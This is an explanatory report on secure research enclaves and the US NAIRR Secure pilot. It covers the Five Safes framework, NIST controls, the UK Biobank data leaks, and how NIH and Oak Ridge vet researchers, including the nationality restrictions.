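# NAIRR Secure and other secure enclaves for sensitive AI research on public computers

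## What a secure enclave is and what it protects against

A secure enclave is a closed computing environment in which approved researchers work on sensitive data or software that they may not take away. Suppose a university researcher wants to train a model to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital within a month of going home. A hospital is willing to let her use its records but not copy them to her laptop, where a theft or careless backup could put several hundred thousand medical histories beyond the hospital's control. Instead, she can log in to an enclave from her office, work on the records through a remote window, and train the model on the enclave's machines. She then applies to take out the finished model and a few tables of results. Someone reviews these before they leave, and the system logs what she does.

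Controlled entry, controlled exit and logging distinguish an enclave from an ordinary well-guarded server. British researchers usually call an enclave a "trusted research environment", the term used in *Trusted Research Environments*, a guide from the health data institute HDR UK. The United States is trying out enclaves on public computers through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme that gives researchers computing, data and models. The NAIRR Task Force's plan for the programme, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), proposed an open zone and a secure zone, with the secure zone consisting of "one or more secure enclaves adhering to a common set of security controls". The Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lead the part of the programme for sensitive data, now called NAIRR Secure.

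A secure enclave is easily confused with a hardware enclave, a protected region of a processor that keeps code and data encrypted and hidden even from whoever runs the machine. A secure enclave is the whole environment, including the staff and the paperwork, and may or may not use such chips. It also differs from a classified system, which holds government secrets and requires its users to have a security clearance. The hospital researcher needs only approval for her project, and everyone involved expects her to publish. This makes an enclave awkward to run, because every project has to take some results out of it.

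### What needs an enclave, and under which rule

HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, governs hospital records. HHS's *Research*, guidance from the US health department, describes several ways a hospital may share records with a researcher. It can get written authorization from each patient, which is not feasible for ten years of past admissions. It can remove identifying details from the records, after which the conditions on research use no longer apply. It can give a "limited data set", without names and other direct identifiers, to a researcher who signs an agreement on its use. Or an ethics or privacy board can waive authorization if it finds that the privacy risk is minimal, that there is an adequate plan to protect and later destroy the identifiers, and that the research would be impracticable without the waiver.

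None of these routes requires an enclave. A hospital chooses an enclave because an "adequate plan" is more credible when the records never leave a machine that the hospital can watch. A separate HIPAA Security Rule covers the technical safeguards. The department has delayed the final version of that rule's revision from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026).

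Human genomes are harder to de-identify because the sequence itself can identify a person. NIH releases them as controlled-access data, available only to approved people for an approved purpose. NIH (2024) requires everyone who holds such data to protect it to a federal security standard, NIST SP 800-171, and to attest that their institution complies. The requirement first applied to genomic repositories. Since 25 February 2026, it has covered downloads from every controlled-access repository that NIH has designated, according to USC Department of Contracts and Grants' *NIH Security Best Practices for Users of NIH Controlled Access Data Repositories* (2026). An April 2025 notice, cited in NIH (2025), barred institutions in "countries of concern" from access altogether.

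Controlled unclassified information is the government's label for material that is not secret but that law or policy still restricts, such as details of weak points in a power grid. CASC's *NIST SP 800-171*, a guide from a coalition of academic computing centres, explains that universities receive this information with federal work, and that the contract or data agreement often requires them to meet the same NIST standard. A separate set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, covers technical data on weapons and other defence equipment. Under these rules, showing a controlled drawing to a foreign student in an American laboratory can count as an export, so an enclave has to restrict access by nationality as well as by project.

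Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are the newest kind of sensitive material, and the rules for protecting them are the least settled. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so companies guard them like other trade secrets. Governments have also begun to take an interest. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models by any foreign national, inside or outside the country, and the company switched both off for all customers to comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered use of the models, not storage of their weights. It is also a poor guide to the current situation, because Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026) announced the general release of a successor. Still, Greenberg Traurig's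 *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that AI developers may need internal controls to establish their users' nationality, which defence laboratories already do.

### The Five Safes

The hospital still has to decide whether to let this researcher in, and on what terms. Most enclaves for health and social data organise that decision around the Five Safes: projects, people, settings, data and outputs. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, trace the scheme to early 2003, when the board of the UK Office for National Statistics considered a proposal for a facility where academics could analyse sensitive records under controlled conditions. The proposal had four headings, and by 2008 the office had added a fifth, "safe data", so that the scheme could also describe files it published openly. A researcher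 in New Zealand suggested the present name, which dates from the early 2010s. The NAIRR Task Force adopted the framework for the American programme. Britain still uses it too, and in *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), the HRA says the government's newest security measures for genomes are based on it.

Under *safe projects*, a committee reads the researcher's proposal and judges whether the intended use of the data is lawful and ethical, who benefits, and what happens to the data when the project ends. The committee would probably approve a model that helps hospital wards plan follow-up visits, but probably not a plan to sell the same predictions to insurers.

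Under *safe people*, the hospital considers how far it can trust her to use the records properly, based on whether she has the technical skill, needs training in confidential data, and is likely to follow procedure. She signs an agreement and takes a course. The doctoral student who will write half the code must do the same, a step that busy research groups are tempted to skip.

*Safe settings* covers the machines and the room. A researcher's remote window might have no internet connection and no way to copy text to her own computer. Green and Ritchie also include whether the system is likely to catch mistakes by authorised users, which matters as much as keeping unauthorised people out.

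For *safe data*, the hospital adjusts the level of detail. It removes names and record numbers, and considers whether the researcher needs full dates of birth or just ages, and whether she needs home addresses at all. Ritchie has suggested, as advice rather than a rule, settling this last, once it is clear who wants the data, for what, and how they will access it.

*Safe outputs* concerns what the researcher takes out of the enclave. If one cell in a table of readmissions by diagnosis and town contains a single patient, neighbours can guess who it is. *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers' data safe*, from the large British health study Our Future Health, calls the checkpoint for outputs an "airlock". Any model she trains must also pass through it, and a model is much harder to inspect than a table because it may have memorised some of the records. The framework offers little help with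 inspecting models. Green and Ritchie limit their account to research such as statistical analysis and set AI modelling aside as a use with different challenges.

The word "safe" is misleading because the five headings are scales, and an enclave can loosen the controls under one if it tightens those under another. Green and Ritchie illustrate this with three releases of the same dataset. If the holder puts it on the open web, nothing restrains the user, so all the protection must come from full anonymisation. In a controlled facility, the holder may do little more than remove direct identifiers, because it relies on human review of each application, compulsory training, an isolated environment and a manual check of every output. A download under licence falls between the two.

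Nobody can define an absolute standard of safety, as critics have objected, but the Five Safes framework never proposed one. A stronger criticism is that the framework becomes a box-ticking exercise, since an organisation can go through all five headings and answer every one of them badly. Ritchie and Green concede this, even though Ritchie has been writing about the framework since 2008 and is hardly neutral. They dismiss as meaningless a British government body's claim to be "Five Safes compliant".

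### Four threats

Secure enclaves protect against outsiders breaking in mainly through safe settings, which include encryption, login checks and isolation from the internet. Safe data limits the damage if those protections fail. The task force had break-ins in mind when it described AI research as a "high-value target". However, the best-documented recent failure of a research platform did not involve a break-in.

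That failure happened at UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers. In April 2026 it found three listings on a Chinese consumer website that offered its participants' data for sale. At least one appeared to cover all 500,000 people, according to Ian Murray's *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* (2026). The data carried no names or addresses, and the charity believes nobody bought the data. UK Biobank (2026) traced the listings to hospitals with approved projects. In one case, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login. In another, a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. These explanations come from the lead researchers at the hospitals, and the charity admits it had little opportunity to verify them independently.

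This is the threat of an approved user misusing access, although in two of the three cases an unapproved person was using an approved account. Safe projects and safe people are supposed to address this threat, and both requirements had been met on paper, since a committee had approved the research and the institutions had signed contracts. But the platform had no check on outputs. Researchers could download their results, and no one screened the files for participants' records. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues from this case that review before access is not enough and that oversight has to continue for as long as people are using the data. The facts support this, because no application form would have revealed that a colleague was going to borrow the password.

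Researchers also leak data by accident. A month before the listings appeared, a Guardian investigation found that scientists had exposed UK Biobank data online dozens of times, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026). One file held hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 participants. With a volunteer's cooperation, a reporter used the person's month and year of birth and the details of one major operation to find their hospital diagnoses. Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, replied that the files contained no names, addresses or dates of birth and that he had no evidence of anyone being identified unwillingly. But a relative or an employer might know the same two facts about a participant and be able to identify them without their consent.

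Safe outputs protects most directly against accidents, and safe data is the backup. The reporter's test suggests that removing names protects people less than it seems to, and NIH's *Strengthening Trust and Leadership* warns that AI in hostile hands is making re-identification much more likely. An enclave helps by keeping the raw files off researchers' own computers. UK Biobank let approved researchers download data until mid-2024, and copies from those years still exist outside its systems.

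The last threat is an operator who looks at the data. Administrators of an ordinary computer system can read almost anything on it, whatever agreements the researchers have signed. Data holders' own staff sometimes abuse their position: Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Cautions Healthcare Worker After Princess of Wales Incident*, reported on a hospital insider who had tried to sell a royal patient's medical records. The Five Safes are weakest on this point. "People" in the framework means the users. Safe settings can include limits on administrators, and Green and Ritchie note that working through the framework may prompt someone to ask who controls access rights, but none of the five headings is devoted to the operator. This is probably because a statistical office running its own facility had little reason to see itself as a threat. The hospital can take the same view if it runs the enclave, but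 a company that puts its model weights on a government supercomputer cannot, since it would be trusting strangers with its whole product. Hardware enclaves exist largely to reduce the need to trust the operator.

### Security controls

The Five Safes cover what an enclave's managers should consider, but not what a system administrator should install. For the latter, institutions use catalogues of security controls. A control is a single required safeguard, such as two-factor login or a regular review of the logs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a large catalogue for federal systems, SP 800-53, and a selection from it, SP 800-171, for universities and companies that hold the government's sensitive but unclassified information. Revision 2 of SP 800-171 has 110 controls in 14 families, such as access control and incident response. Revision 3, from May 2024,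 has 97 controls in 17 families, but it is not obviously less work to meet, since CASC counts 390 separate points for an institution to document, up from 320 in Revision 2.

Most of the controls in SP 800-171 belong under safe settings, with some training and staff screening under safe people. The standard does not cover a committee's judgement of whether a project deserves the data, or the statistical skill needed to notice that a table could identify a patient. A university could therefore meet every control and still release a file that identifies someone.

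## How NAIRR Secure was designed and what it has delivered

The designers of the American programme wanted to combine the judgement used in the Five Safes with NIST's checklists. Congress had ordered the design work in a 2020 law, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, set up the NAIRR Task Force with the White House science office. The task force had twelve members, drawn equally from universities, government and private organisations. It aimed to widen access to AI research, much of which needs data and computing on a scale that only well-funded companies and universities can afford. In January 2023, after eighteen months' work, it proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a shared national resource, including $2.25 billion for the computers, data, training and software that researchers would use.

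An independent organisation, which the task force called the Operating Entity, would run the NAIRR's website, allocate computing time, support users and set rules. Supercomputing centres, cloud companies and data repositories would own the equipment and supply it as a service. This arrangement is harder to secure than a single site because a hospital's records might end up with any of several providers, each with its own security practices.

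### The two-zone plan

To address this, the task force proposed two zones, NAIRR-Open and NAIRR-Secure. All providers within a zone would follow the same security and access rules, but the rules would differ between zones. The open zone would often favour convenience, so that a class of students could sign on once and start work. The secure zone would put protection first. It would have to satisfy HIPAA and the rules for controlled unclassified information, and would be suitable for analysing protected data from federal agencies.

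With uniform rules, a hospital that had approved one enclave in the zone would not have to start again with the next, and a researcher who outgrew one machine could move to another without renegotiating her agreement. But the rules have to be strict enough for the most sensitive data in the zone, so someone studying mildly sensitive survey answers might have to follow precautions meant for details of the power grid. The task force left room to address this by asking for "at least two" zones, so that the Operating Entity could add a middle one later.

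A specialised provider would run the secure zone. It would report to the Operating Entity like any other provider, but it would also monitor security and make sure that its projects complied with the controls. If the owner of the data required an authorization to operate, this provider would have to obtain it. Before a federal agency puts its data on a computer system, a senior official normally has to review the safeguards and accept the remaining risk in writing. That decision is the authorization, and preparing the evidence for it can take many months. University laboratories lack the staff and time for this, so giving the job to one experienced provider was probably the most useful idea in the plan.

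Approval to use a secure machine would not include approval to use any particular data. For resources that the government owns or controls, the task force wrote that NAIRR "should not bypass existing access approval processes" and should send researchers through them. A geneticist would apply to NAIRR for computing time and to NIH for the genomes. For restricted data held by federal statistical agencies, she would use the Standard Application Process, a single portal that those agencies share. The institution responsible for the data would still decide who can use it, but researchers would have to apply twice, and a project could stall if one committee were slower than the other.

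The plan was less settled on where to store the data. AI training datasets can run to many terabytes, which take hours to move over the commercial internet, so the task force generally wanted data stored beside the computers. It made an exception for confidential datasets, which could stay where they were, with copies of some placed near the machines for speed. This suits the data's owners, who would rather not part with it, but works badly for training large models, which requires reading all the training data at least once and often several times. The task force also proposed a working group with the statistical agencies to consider a secure node for large-scale AI analysis of government data, which would have addressed this problem for those records.

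### What the partners brought to the pilot

The task force expected Congress to authorise and fund the programme first, with an optional pilot alongside, but the pilot came first. An executive order of October 2023 gave NSF 90 days to launch it, according to the Regenstrief Institute, an Indiana health research organisation that joined as a partner. NSF met the deadline in January 2024. Nobody can build and authorise a new enclave in 90 days, so the agencies and companies offered resources they already had.

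The pilot had four parts: NAIRR Open, NAIRR Secure, NAIRR Software and NAIRR Classroom. The Department of Energy and NIH jointly led NAIRR Secure, which made sense because the department runs some of the world's largest supercomputers, for both classified and open work, and NIH holds much of the medical data that researchers want to use. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Advancing Safe and Secure AI Research Infrastructure* (2024), the two agencies would support research that needed protected resources and would "assemble exemplar privacy preserving resources". This was a modest initial aim, since a collection of examples can show what is possible without creating a zone with common rules.

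The department's main contribution was Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The department had planned to shut Summit down at the end of 2023 but kept it running through October 2024. Researchers on Summit would have access to CITADEL, a system for handling protected health records on Oak Ridge's supercomputers, which the laboratory had developed with the Department of Veterans Affairs.

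NIH offered biomedical datasets and its computing and data platforms, with both open and controlled access. Veterans Affairs joined to collaborate on health projects that would serve veterans and other patients. NSF lists its contribution as expertise, training and lessons from its own AI pilots, and mentions no dataset or machine.

Three private partners gave resources specifically for NAIRR Secure. Datavant, a health data company, contributed $2.6 million in software access and staff time for the NIH side of the work. Its software links patient records from different sources. For example, a researcher studying whether a cancer treatment damages the heart may need to connect a patient's cancer diagnosis at one hospital with a heart attack at another. Privacy-preserving record linkage turns names and birth dates into coded tokens at each hospital, so the researcher can match the tokens without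 seeing the names.

Palantir, which makes software for analysing large datasets, gave computing hours and support on its Foundry and AIP platforms, which NIH already had. The gift was meant to expand the National Clinical Cohort Collaborative, NIH's collection of patient records from many hospitals. The Regenstrief Institute offered large clinical datasets from everyday health care.

Other partners contributed resources that researchers with sensitive data could use, although NSF does not list them under NAIRR Secure. Microsoft's $20 million in cloud credits came with resources for HIPAA-compliant computing. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for analysing data without collecting it in one place, offered its tools and up to $500,000 in cloud credits.

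The contributions listed under NAIRR Secure are almost all for health research. Summit could in principle have served any field, but the rest are patient records, biomedical platforms and the software to work on them. None was meant for model weights or for controlled unclassified information, which the task force had named as a purpose of the zone. An engineer with restricted data on the power grid would therefore have found little to apply for. The focus on health is unsurprising with NIH as one of the two leaders, and it is a sensible place to begin because the demand is large and the rules are familiar.

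### After Summit

Summit's part in NAIRR Secure was never quite clear. At the launch, the Department of Energy said it was extending the machine's life to support NAIRR Secure, but its programme page, *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR)*, says the extension is for "AI-enabled open science supercomputing". Both can be true, since a large machine can run open and protected work at different times or on different parts. Projects on Summit were therefore not necessarily secure ones. When the first 35 NAIRR projects received computing time in 2024, eight got access to machines supported by the department, including Summit, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. Those figures cover the whole pilot, not just NAIRR Secure.

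The extension ran out in October 2024, but in July 2026 the Department of Energy's NAIRR page still listed Summit and named no replacement. NSF also still listed time on Summit as the department's contribution. The only other computing resource on the department's list is a collection of experimental AI processors at Argonne National Laboratory, which the department offers for open research. Sensitive projects may well have moved to another Oak Ridge supercomputer, but neither list names one that a university researcher could request.

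### Demonstration projects and the missing count

NSF funded experiments separately through a 2024 call, *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot Demonstration Projects* (NSF 24-093). It invited teams of AI researchers, scientists from other fields and computing specialists to show what a full NAIRR might do. New teams could receive up to $300,000 over a maximum of two years, and teams that already held NSF grants could ask for a supplement. Each team first had to send a three-page outline, and NSF would consider a full proposal only if it approved the outline.

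The call, which NSF has since archived, does not mention sensitive data. A year later, however, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) described the demonstration projects as including "secure environments for sensitive data", without naming any of them or giving the amounts awarded. The call's terms suggest that they were small. A grant of $150,000 a year would probably pay for about one engineer, and every project had to rely on at least one resource already in the pilot. A team could have tested a new way of using an existing enclave on that money, but could hardly have built and staffed one. A March 2026 copy of the pilot's home page, preserved by Longterm Wiki, gives a total of 23 demonstration projects on infrastructure and data, but does not separate out those that handled sensitive data.

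No public total counts NAIRR Secure separately. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025), an April 2025 slide deck by the director of the NSF office that runs the pilot, lists "over 20 funded projects and pilots", which included NAIRR Secure but also the technical demonstrations, NAIRR Classroom, community workshops and contributed datasets. By July 2026 NSF was reporting more than 600 research projects, and its later announcement of a permanent operating centre raised the figure to more than 800. These totals cover all of NAIRR, so a project to recognise crop pests from photographs counts the same as one on cancer records. Neither NSF's programme page nor the Department of Energy's gives a number of projects, users or enclaves for NAIRR Secure.

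One named project is Oak Ridge's work on synthetic cancer reports, which used NAIRR Secure resources and was presented at the programme's first annual meeting in February 2025, according to OpenMined's *One Year In*. When a doctor removes a possible tumour, a pathologist examines it and writes a report, and public cancer registries collect these reports from across a state or region. Gounley, an Oak Ridge researcher, says his group supplies the registries with models that read the reports and assign each case a code. Better models need more reports to learn from, but privacy law makes the originals hard to share. The group has therefore been testing whether a language model can write invented reports that are realistic enough to be useful without revealing anything about real patients.

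This is a good use of an enclave, because the sensitive records stay inside and, if the method works, the synthetic ones can circulate. But it is weak evidence that NAIRR Secure has given outsiders access, because the team works at the laboratory that hosted the programme's supercomputer, and the Department of Energy had already announced a project on synthetic pathology reports, apparently the same one, in its launch press release. A harder test would be whether a university with no previous ties to Oak Ridge or NIH could use NAIRR Secure to work on its own hospital's data. None of the public accounts of NAIRR Secure describes such a case.

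Researchers wanted secure resources, so lack of interest is not the explanation. Antypas listed demand for them among the lessons of the pilot's first year, and researchers who answered an early request for information named the difficulty of lawfully using large sensitive datasets as an obstacle. Participants at the 2025 meeting heard that non-open datasets exceed open ones by four to six orders of magnitude, or a factor of ten thousand to a million. OpenMined, which reported the figure, makes tools for such data and has an interest in the gap looking wide. It also reported a complaint that there was no standard approach to managing sensitive information, although the secure zone's uniform rules were supposed to provide one.

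### The Operations Center

NAIRR continued under the Trump administration, whose AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a permanent operating organisation. NSF invited bids that September. On 1 September 2026, UC San Diego Today's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR* announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead the NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, for $35 million over five years. Dan Stanzione, who directs the Texas centre, sat on the task force that drew up the two zones.

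NSF expects the new centre to set "appropriate security requirements for users, partners, and resources", and asked for leaders with enough cybersecurity experience to do so. But NSF will not pay the centre to buy or run the computers researchers use, and the centre may not use the award to hold competitions that choose and fund new resources. It could therefore write a standard for secure enclaves, but it would depend on federal agencies and private partners to build enclaves that meet the standard or to improve the ones they have. Its leverage over the private partners is limited, because most of them donate their resources and can stop if they find a requirement too expensive.

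None of the centre's published tasks covers secure computing either. UC San Diego Today lists seven, among them coordinating the providers, building a single national portal, supporting users and moving suitable functions out of the pilot. NSF does not mention NAIRR Secure in its own announcement. It says the centre will work with three other NSF programmes, which cover regional computing hubs, national data systems and the value of existing scientific datasets, but it does not describe any of them as hosting protected data. The call for bids also sets no milestone for a secure zone. It requires the centre to take over the pilot's website within a year of the award and present a plan for allocating resources and supporting users, with a review after two years.

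NAIRR Secure belongs to the Department of Energy and NIH, which may be why NSF left it out of its own contract. In July 2026 NSF still listed it as one of four parts of the programme, alongside NAIRR for Research, NAIRR Data and Models, and NAIRR Classroom. But NSF described it more tentatively than the others. It said that the other parts expand access to resources, make software and data work together, or train people, while NAIRR Secure, two and a half years after the pilot began, is "exploring" the use of protected infrastructure and the benefits of secure environments.

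The programme's status is a little uncertain. NSF speaks of turning the pilot into a lasting national capability, but in October 2026 it still listed the programme as a pilot in the menu on its *Super Intelligence* page. NSF has begun replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" on its website because an executive order of 29 September told agencies to adopt the term.

### Plan and result

The two zones now exist mainly in name. The pilot produced a group of separate platforms and donations instead of enclaves with shared rules. In mid-2024, the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirmed that privacy and security measures varied between resources and that providers might differ. The Operations Center may yet impose more uniform rules. Until it does, the researcher with the hospital records has to persuade her hospital to trust each provider separately, and it helps her little that both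 belong to NAIRR.

NSF has not named a specialised provider to run the secure zone and obtain authorizations for the zone as a whole. The Department of Energy and NIH manage their own systems and can obtain authorizations for them, as federal agencies must anyway. A university enclave that wanted to join and hold federal data would have to obtain authorization on its own, the burden the task force had wanted to lift from universities.

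The pilot left existing approvals in place, as planned. NIH's contribution includes controlled access to its platforms, and its security rules, which it has since tightened, apply to its controlled data wherever researchers use it. This was the easiest part of the plan to follow because there was no central secure system that could have offered a way around the existing committees.

Much of the shortfall comes from a lack of money. The task force wanted $55 million to $65 million a year for the Operating Entity alone. The Operations Center will receive an average of $7 million a year for a narrower job. The pilot has relied on existing federal machines and donations instead of the $2.25 billion proposed for resources. Donations suit open research better than secure research. A company can give away spare computing hours at little cost, but an enclave also needs people to vet users, check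 outputs and read the logs for as long as it holds the data. Few companies donate staff for that long.

The wider budget has little room to help. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*, a study that NSF commissioned on its future computing strategy, warns that the number of researchers who depend on shared computing and the price of the hardware are both rising faster than public investment. If NSF has to choose, it will find it easier to justify more processors for everyone than a protected environment for a few hundred medical researchers.

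The task force also wanted a way to judge the results. It proposed a public register of projects listing the team, the data used and the expected results, and it budgeted $5 million a year for an outside evaluator of the Operating Entity and the programme. The pilot publishes its awards, with the names of the lead researchers and summaries of their work. NSF has said only that it "may" support a separate evaluation body. An evaluator could start with simple questions about NAIRR Secure, such as how many teams from outside the lead agencies have applied, how long they waited and how many got in.

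## Vetting people and projects

An outside team that wants to use NAIRR for sensitive research needs approval from several bodies, each with its own form and timetable. Suppose a geneticist at an American university wants to train a model that predicts how tumours respond to treatment. The genomes are in NIH's Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which links genetic sequences to health information, and her laboratory's computers are too small for the job. She has to ask NAIRR for computing time, NIH for the data and the computing centre for an account. Her university also has to vouch for her.

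### Computing time from NAIRR

The geneticist's request to NAIRR can be up to three pages long. Everyone on her team must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States, according to *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a webinar for applicants (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025). They don't have to be US citizens unless the owner of a particular machine requires it. Eligible organisations include universities, non-profits, government agencies, and start-ups and small businesses with federal grants, according to *NAIRR Program*, a page from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility. NAIRR ignores requests from personal email addresses.

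At least two reviewers read the request and can reject it. They consider whether it fits the programme's focus areas, one of which is using AI on sensitive data from several sources. They also judge whether the method is feasible, whether the team has the right experience and whether it needs as much computing as it requests. Michael and Middelkoop warn applicants that the figures in their request must add up. A committee with a member from every provider then matches successful projects to machines, but each machine's own eligibility rules can still exclude a team.

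Reviewers mostly judge the science. Applicants must mention restrictions such as HIPAA or export controls, which helps the committee find a suitable machine, but none of the published criteria covers whether they would handle the data safely. This is reasonable, since NAIRR leaves the data's owner to decide whom to trust with it. An award of computing time is therefore very little evidence that NIH should trust an applicant with genomic data.

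### Data from NIH

NIH is much stricter about who may apply. Its *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) requires the applicant to be a permanent employee at the level of a professor or senior researcher, and to directly oversee the laboratory's staff and trainees. Postdoctoral researchers and graduate students, who will probably write most of the code, cannot apply.

The geneticist lists the datasets she wants and her collaborators at the university, and describes her objectives, study design and analysis plan. She must also show that her project respects any limits on the data's use. For instance, if the patients agreed only to cancer research, she cannot use their genomes to study heart disease. Collaborators at other institutions used to file separate, identical requests, but NIH (2026) describes a new system in which they can sign hers.

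The request then goes to the university's signing official, an administrator who can legally bind the institution. The official confirms that the geneticist works there and is senior enough to apply, and can refuse to certify the request. NIH does not let one person be both requester and signing official.

If the official certifies the request, a data access committee of federal employees decides whether to approve the proposed use. The geneticist and the official also sign an agreement, on behalf of themselves and the university, to meet NIH's security standard and not to identify participants, sell the data or pass it to anyone outside the request. They must report any breach within 24 hours of discovering it and send a detailed account within three business days of that report. If either breaks the terms, NIH can suspend the whole university's access to all of NIH's controlled data. Other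 laboratories there may depend on the same access, so the university has a good reason to supervise the geneticist.

NIH's identity checks are still uneven. NIH wants every repository to adopt a federal standard that requires solid evidence of an applicant's identity. Until then, a repository may use a weaker check with an extra safeguard. Confirming that the requester and the signing official both have institutional email addresses is enough, though this shows only that someone controls a university account. In September 2026, NIH's chief information officer, Maureen Falvella, said the agency was strengthening its checks with services such as Login.gov and ID.me.

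### Training and a computing account

The university may add its own conditions. Virginia Tech's *Accessing NIH Controlled-Access Datasets* requires every team member to take a course on research security and sign a user agreement. Employees must also take a cybersecurity course, and nobody may use a personal laptop to reach the university's secure systems. These requirements apply to students as well as the professor, so they partly make up for NIH's focus on the person in charge.

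Virginia Tech also points out that most NIH repositories ask applicants how they will protect the data. The geneticist therefore needs to know where she will work before she asks for the genomes. But NAIRR tells applicants not to request a machine until they are ready to use it, and she is not ready until she has the genomes. Virginia Tech's researchers can avoid this problem by naming the university's own enclave on the NIH form, using wording the university supplies. Researchers whose universities have no enclave can't do this, and they are the ones who need NAIRR Secure most.

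If NAIRR sends the project to Oak Ridge, each team member must apply for an account with the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which runs the laboratory's supercomputers for outside researchers. Under OLCF's *PI Agreement* (2024), the project leader approves each application and must report any change in the project's scope so that the laboratory can reconsider export controls. For some machines, staff also confirm the user's identity and check that they hold the right login token, which they can do by video call, according to OLCF's *Documents and Forms*. Researchers need a separate account for each protected project, and it works only for that project, according to OLCF's *Scalable Protected Infrastructure (SPI)*.

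The laboratory can refuse an account even if NIH and NAIRR have both approved the project. However, OLCF makes the owners of information responsible for deciding whether it is sensitive. If the geneticist mislabelled her genomes, she could use a valid account to put them on an ordinary part of the machine.

### Renewal and close-out

NIH approves access for no more than a year. To renew it, the geneticist reports her progress and publications, any violations, and any intellectual property from the data. She can update her team at the same time, and the signing official has to certify the request again. NAIRR projects also last up to twelve months, but the two periods may start at different times. If NIH took four months longer than NAIRR to approve her, she could lose a third of her computing time.

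When she finishes, she and the official must confirm that they have destroyed every copy of the data, including copies on outside computing services, except those the law requires them to keep. If she changes jobs, she must close the project and apply again through her new employer.

The weak point is the confirmation that the genomes have been deleted. NIH estimates that a renewal or close-out takes the researcher 15 minutes and the signing official 18. The official cannot search a laboratory's disks and backups in that time, and so presumably relies on the researcher's word. Confirmation is more reliable if the genomes have never left an enclave, because the enclave's operator can delete them without having to find copies elsewhere.

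### Nationality and location

Since 4 April 2025, NIH has barred institutions in China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and in Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from multiple databases under its *Implementation Update* (2025), so their applications never reach a committee. The ban also ended projects already under way, according to a spokesperson quoted in Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*. It covered a cancer statistics database that many Chinese scientists used, so it hindered ordinary medical research.

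NIH based the ban on an executive order and a Justice Department rule, 28 CFR Part 202. The rule is meant to keep Americans' bulk sensitive data from countries of concern and "covered persons", as UCSF's *NIH Policy on Enhancing Security Measures for Human Biospecimens (NOT-OD-25-160)* explains. Covered persons include companies at least half owned by firms from those countries, and people who live there or work for such companies. The rule applies to genomes from more than 100 Americans or health records from more than 10,000, even if the data doesn't include names. It prohibits some transactions, such as selling the data, and allows others only with security measures. It exempts work under federal grants and contracts, which may be one reason NIH issued its own ban.

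Both measures depend mainly on where people and institutions are, and on who owns or employs them. The Department of Energy also considers citizenship. Under its *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), its laboratories review foreign nationals according to risk before giving them access to sites, information or technologies. Berkeley Lab says that logging in remotely can count as access. Its *Sensitive Subjects* says that non-citizens must pass a review before starting any work on subjects such as export-controlled technology or the weak points of energy infrastructure.

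Oak Ridge goes further and denies OLCF accounts to applicants from Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. One version of the OLCF policy guide adds Sudan. An Iranian scientist in the geneticist's laboratory could therefore work on NIH's genomes at the university but not on Oak Ridge's supercomputer. A Chinese colleague could do both if she passed the Department of Energy's review. A French scientist at a university in Shanghai could do neither through that university, because NIH would refuse him over its location and NAIRR would refuse him because it is outside the United States. Under the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions for DOE O 142.3B Change 1*, written for an earlier version of the order, he would also have counted as a national of a "country of risk" because of his employer.

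A location rule addresses the risk that a government could compel an institution to hand over its data. A citizenship rule addresses pressure on individuals, for example through relatives in their home country, but it affects many honest researchers and misses any American who is willing to sell a copy. Citizenship rules are also hard to apply on a shared machine. OLCF's *Sensitive Data Rules* warn users that foreign nationals may be on the system while their code is running, so a project that admits only Americans still relies on the technical barriers between projects.

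### Accrediting a researcher once

Britain vets researchers and projects separately. Under the Digital Economy Act 2017, the UK Statistics Authority accredits researchers to work with unpublished government data with direct identifiers removed. Applicants need a degree with substantial mathematics or statistics content, or three years' experience in quantitative research. They must also take a course on using confidential data safely, pass a test and sign a declaration. Accreditation lasts five years and covers any number of projects. People with less experience can get provisional accreditation and work under a fully accredited researcher.

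A panel still has to approve each project, and the enclave needs its own accreditation, but nobody has to check again that the researcher knows how to handle confidential data. With dbGaP, by contrast, the average lead researcher submits about four requests a year, each followed by a renewal or close-out, and the signing official has to certify them all.

The British scheme is better at vetting the people who do the work, because a doctoral student has to pass the test herself, while NIH relies on her professor to supervise her. NIH's yearly renewal is probably better at catching people who have changed jobs. The two could be combined, since NIH already plans for repositories to accept digital "passports" that carry a researcher's permissions between systems, and these could also include proof of training. The British scheme would not help the hospital researcher with her readmissions model,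 though, because the Act's research powers do not extend to health service bodies.

### Waiting times, refusals and breaches

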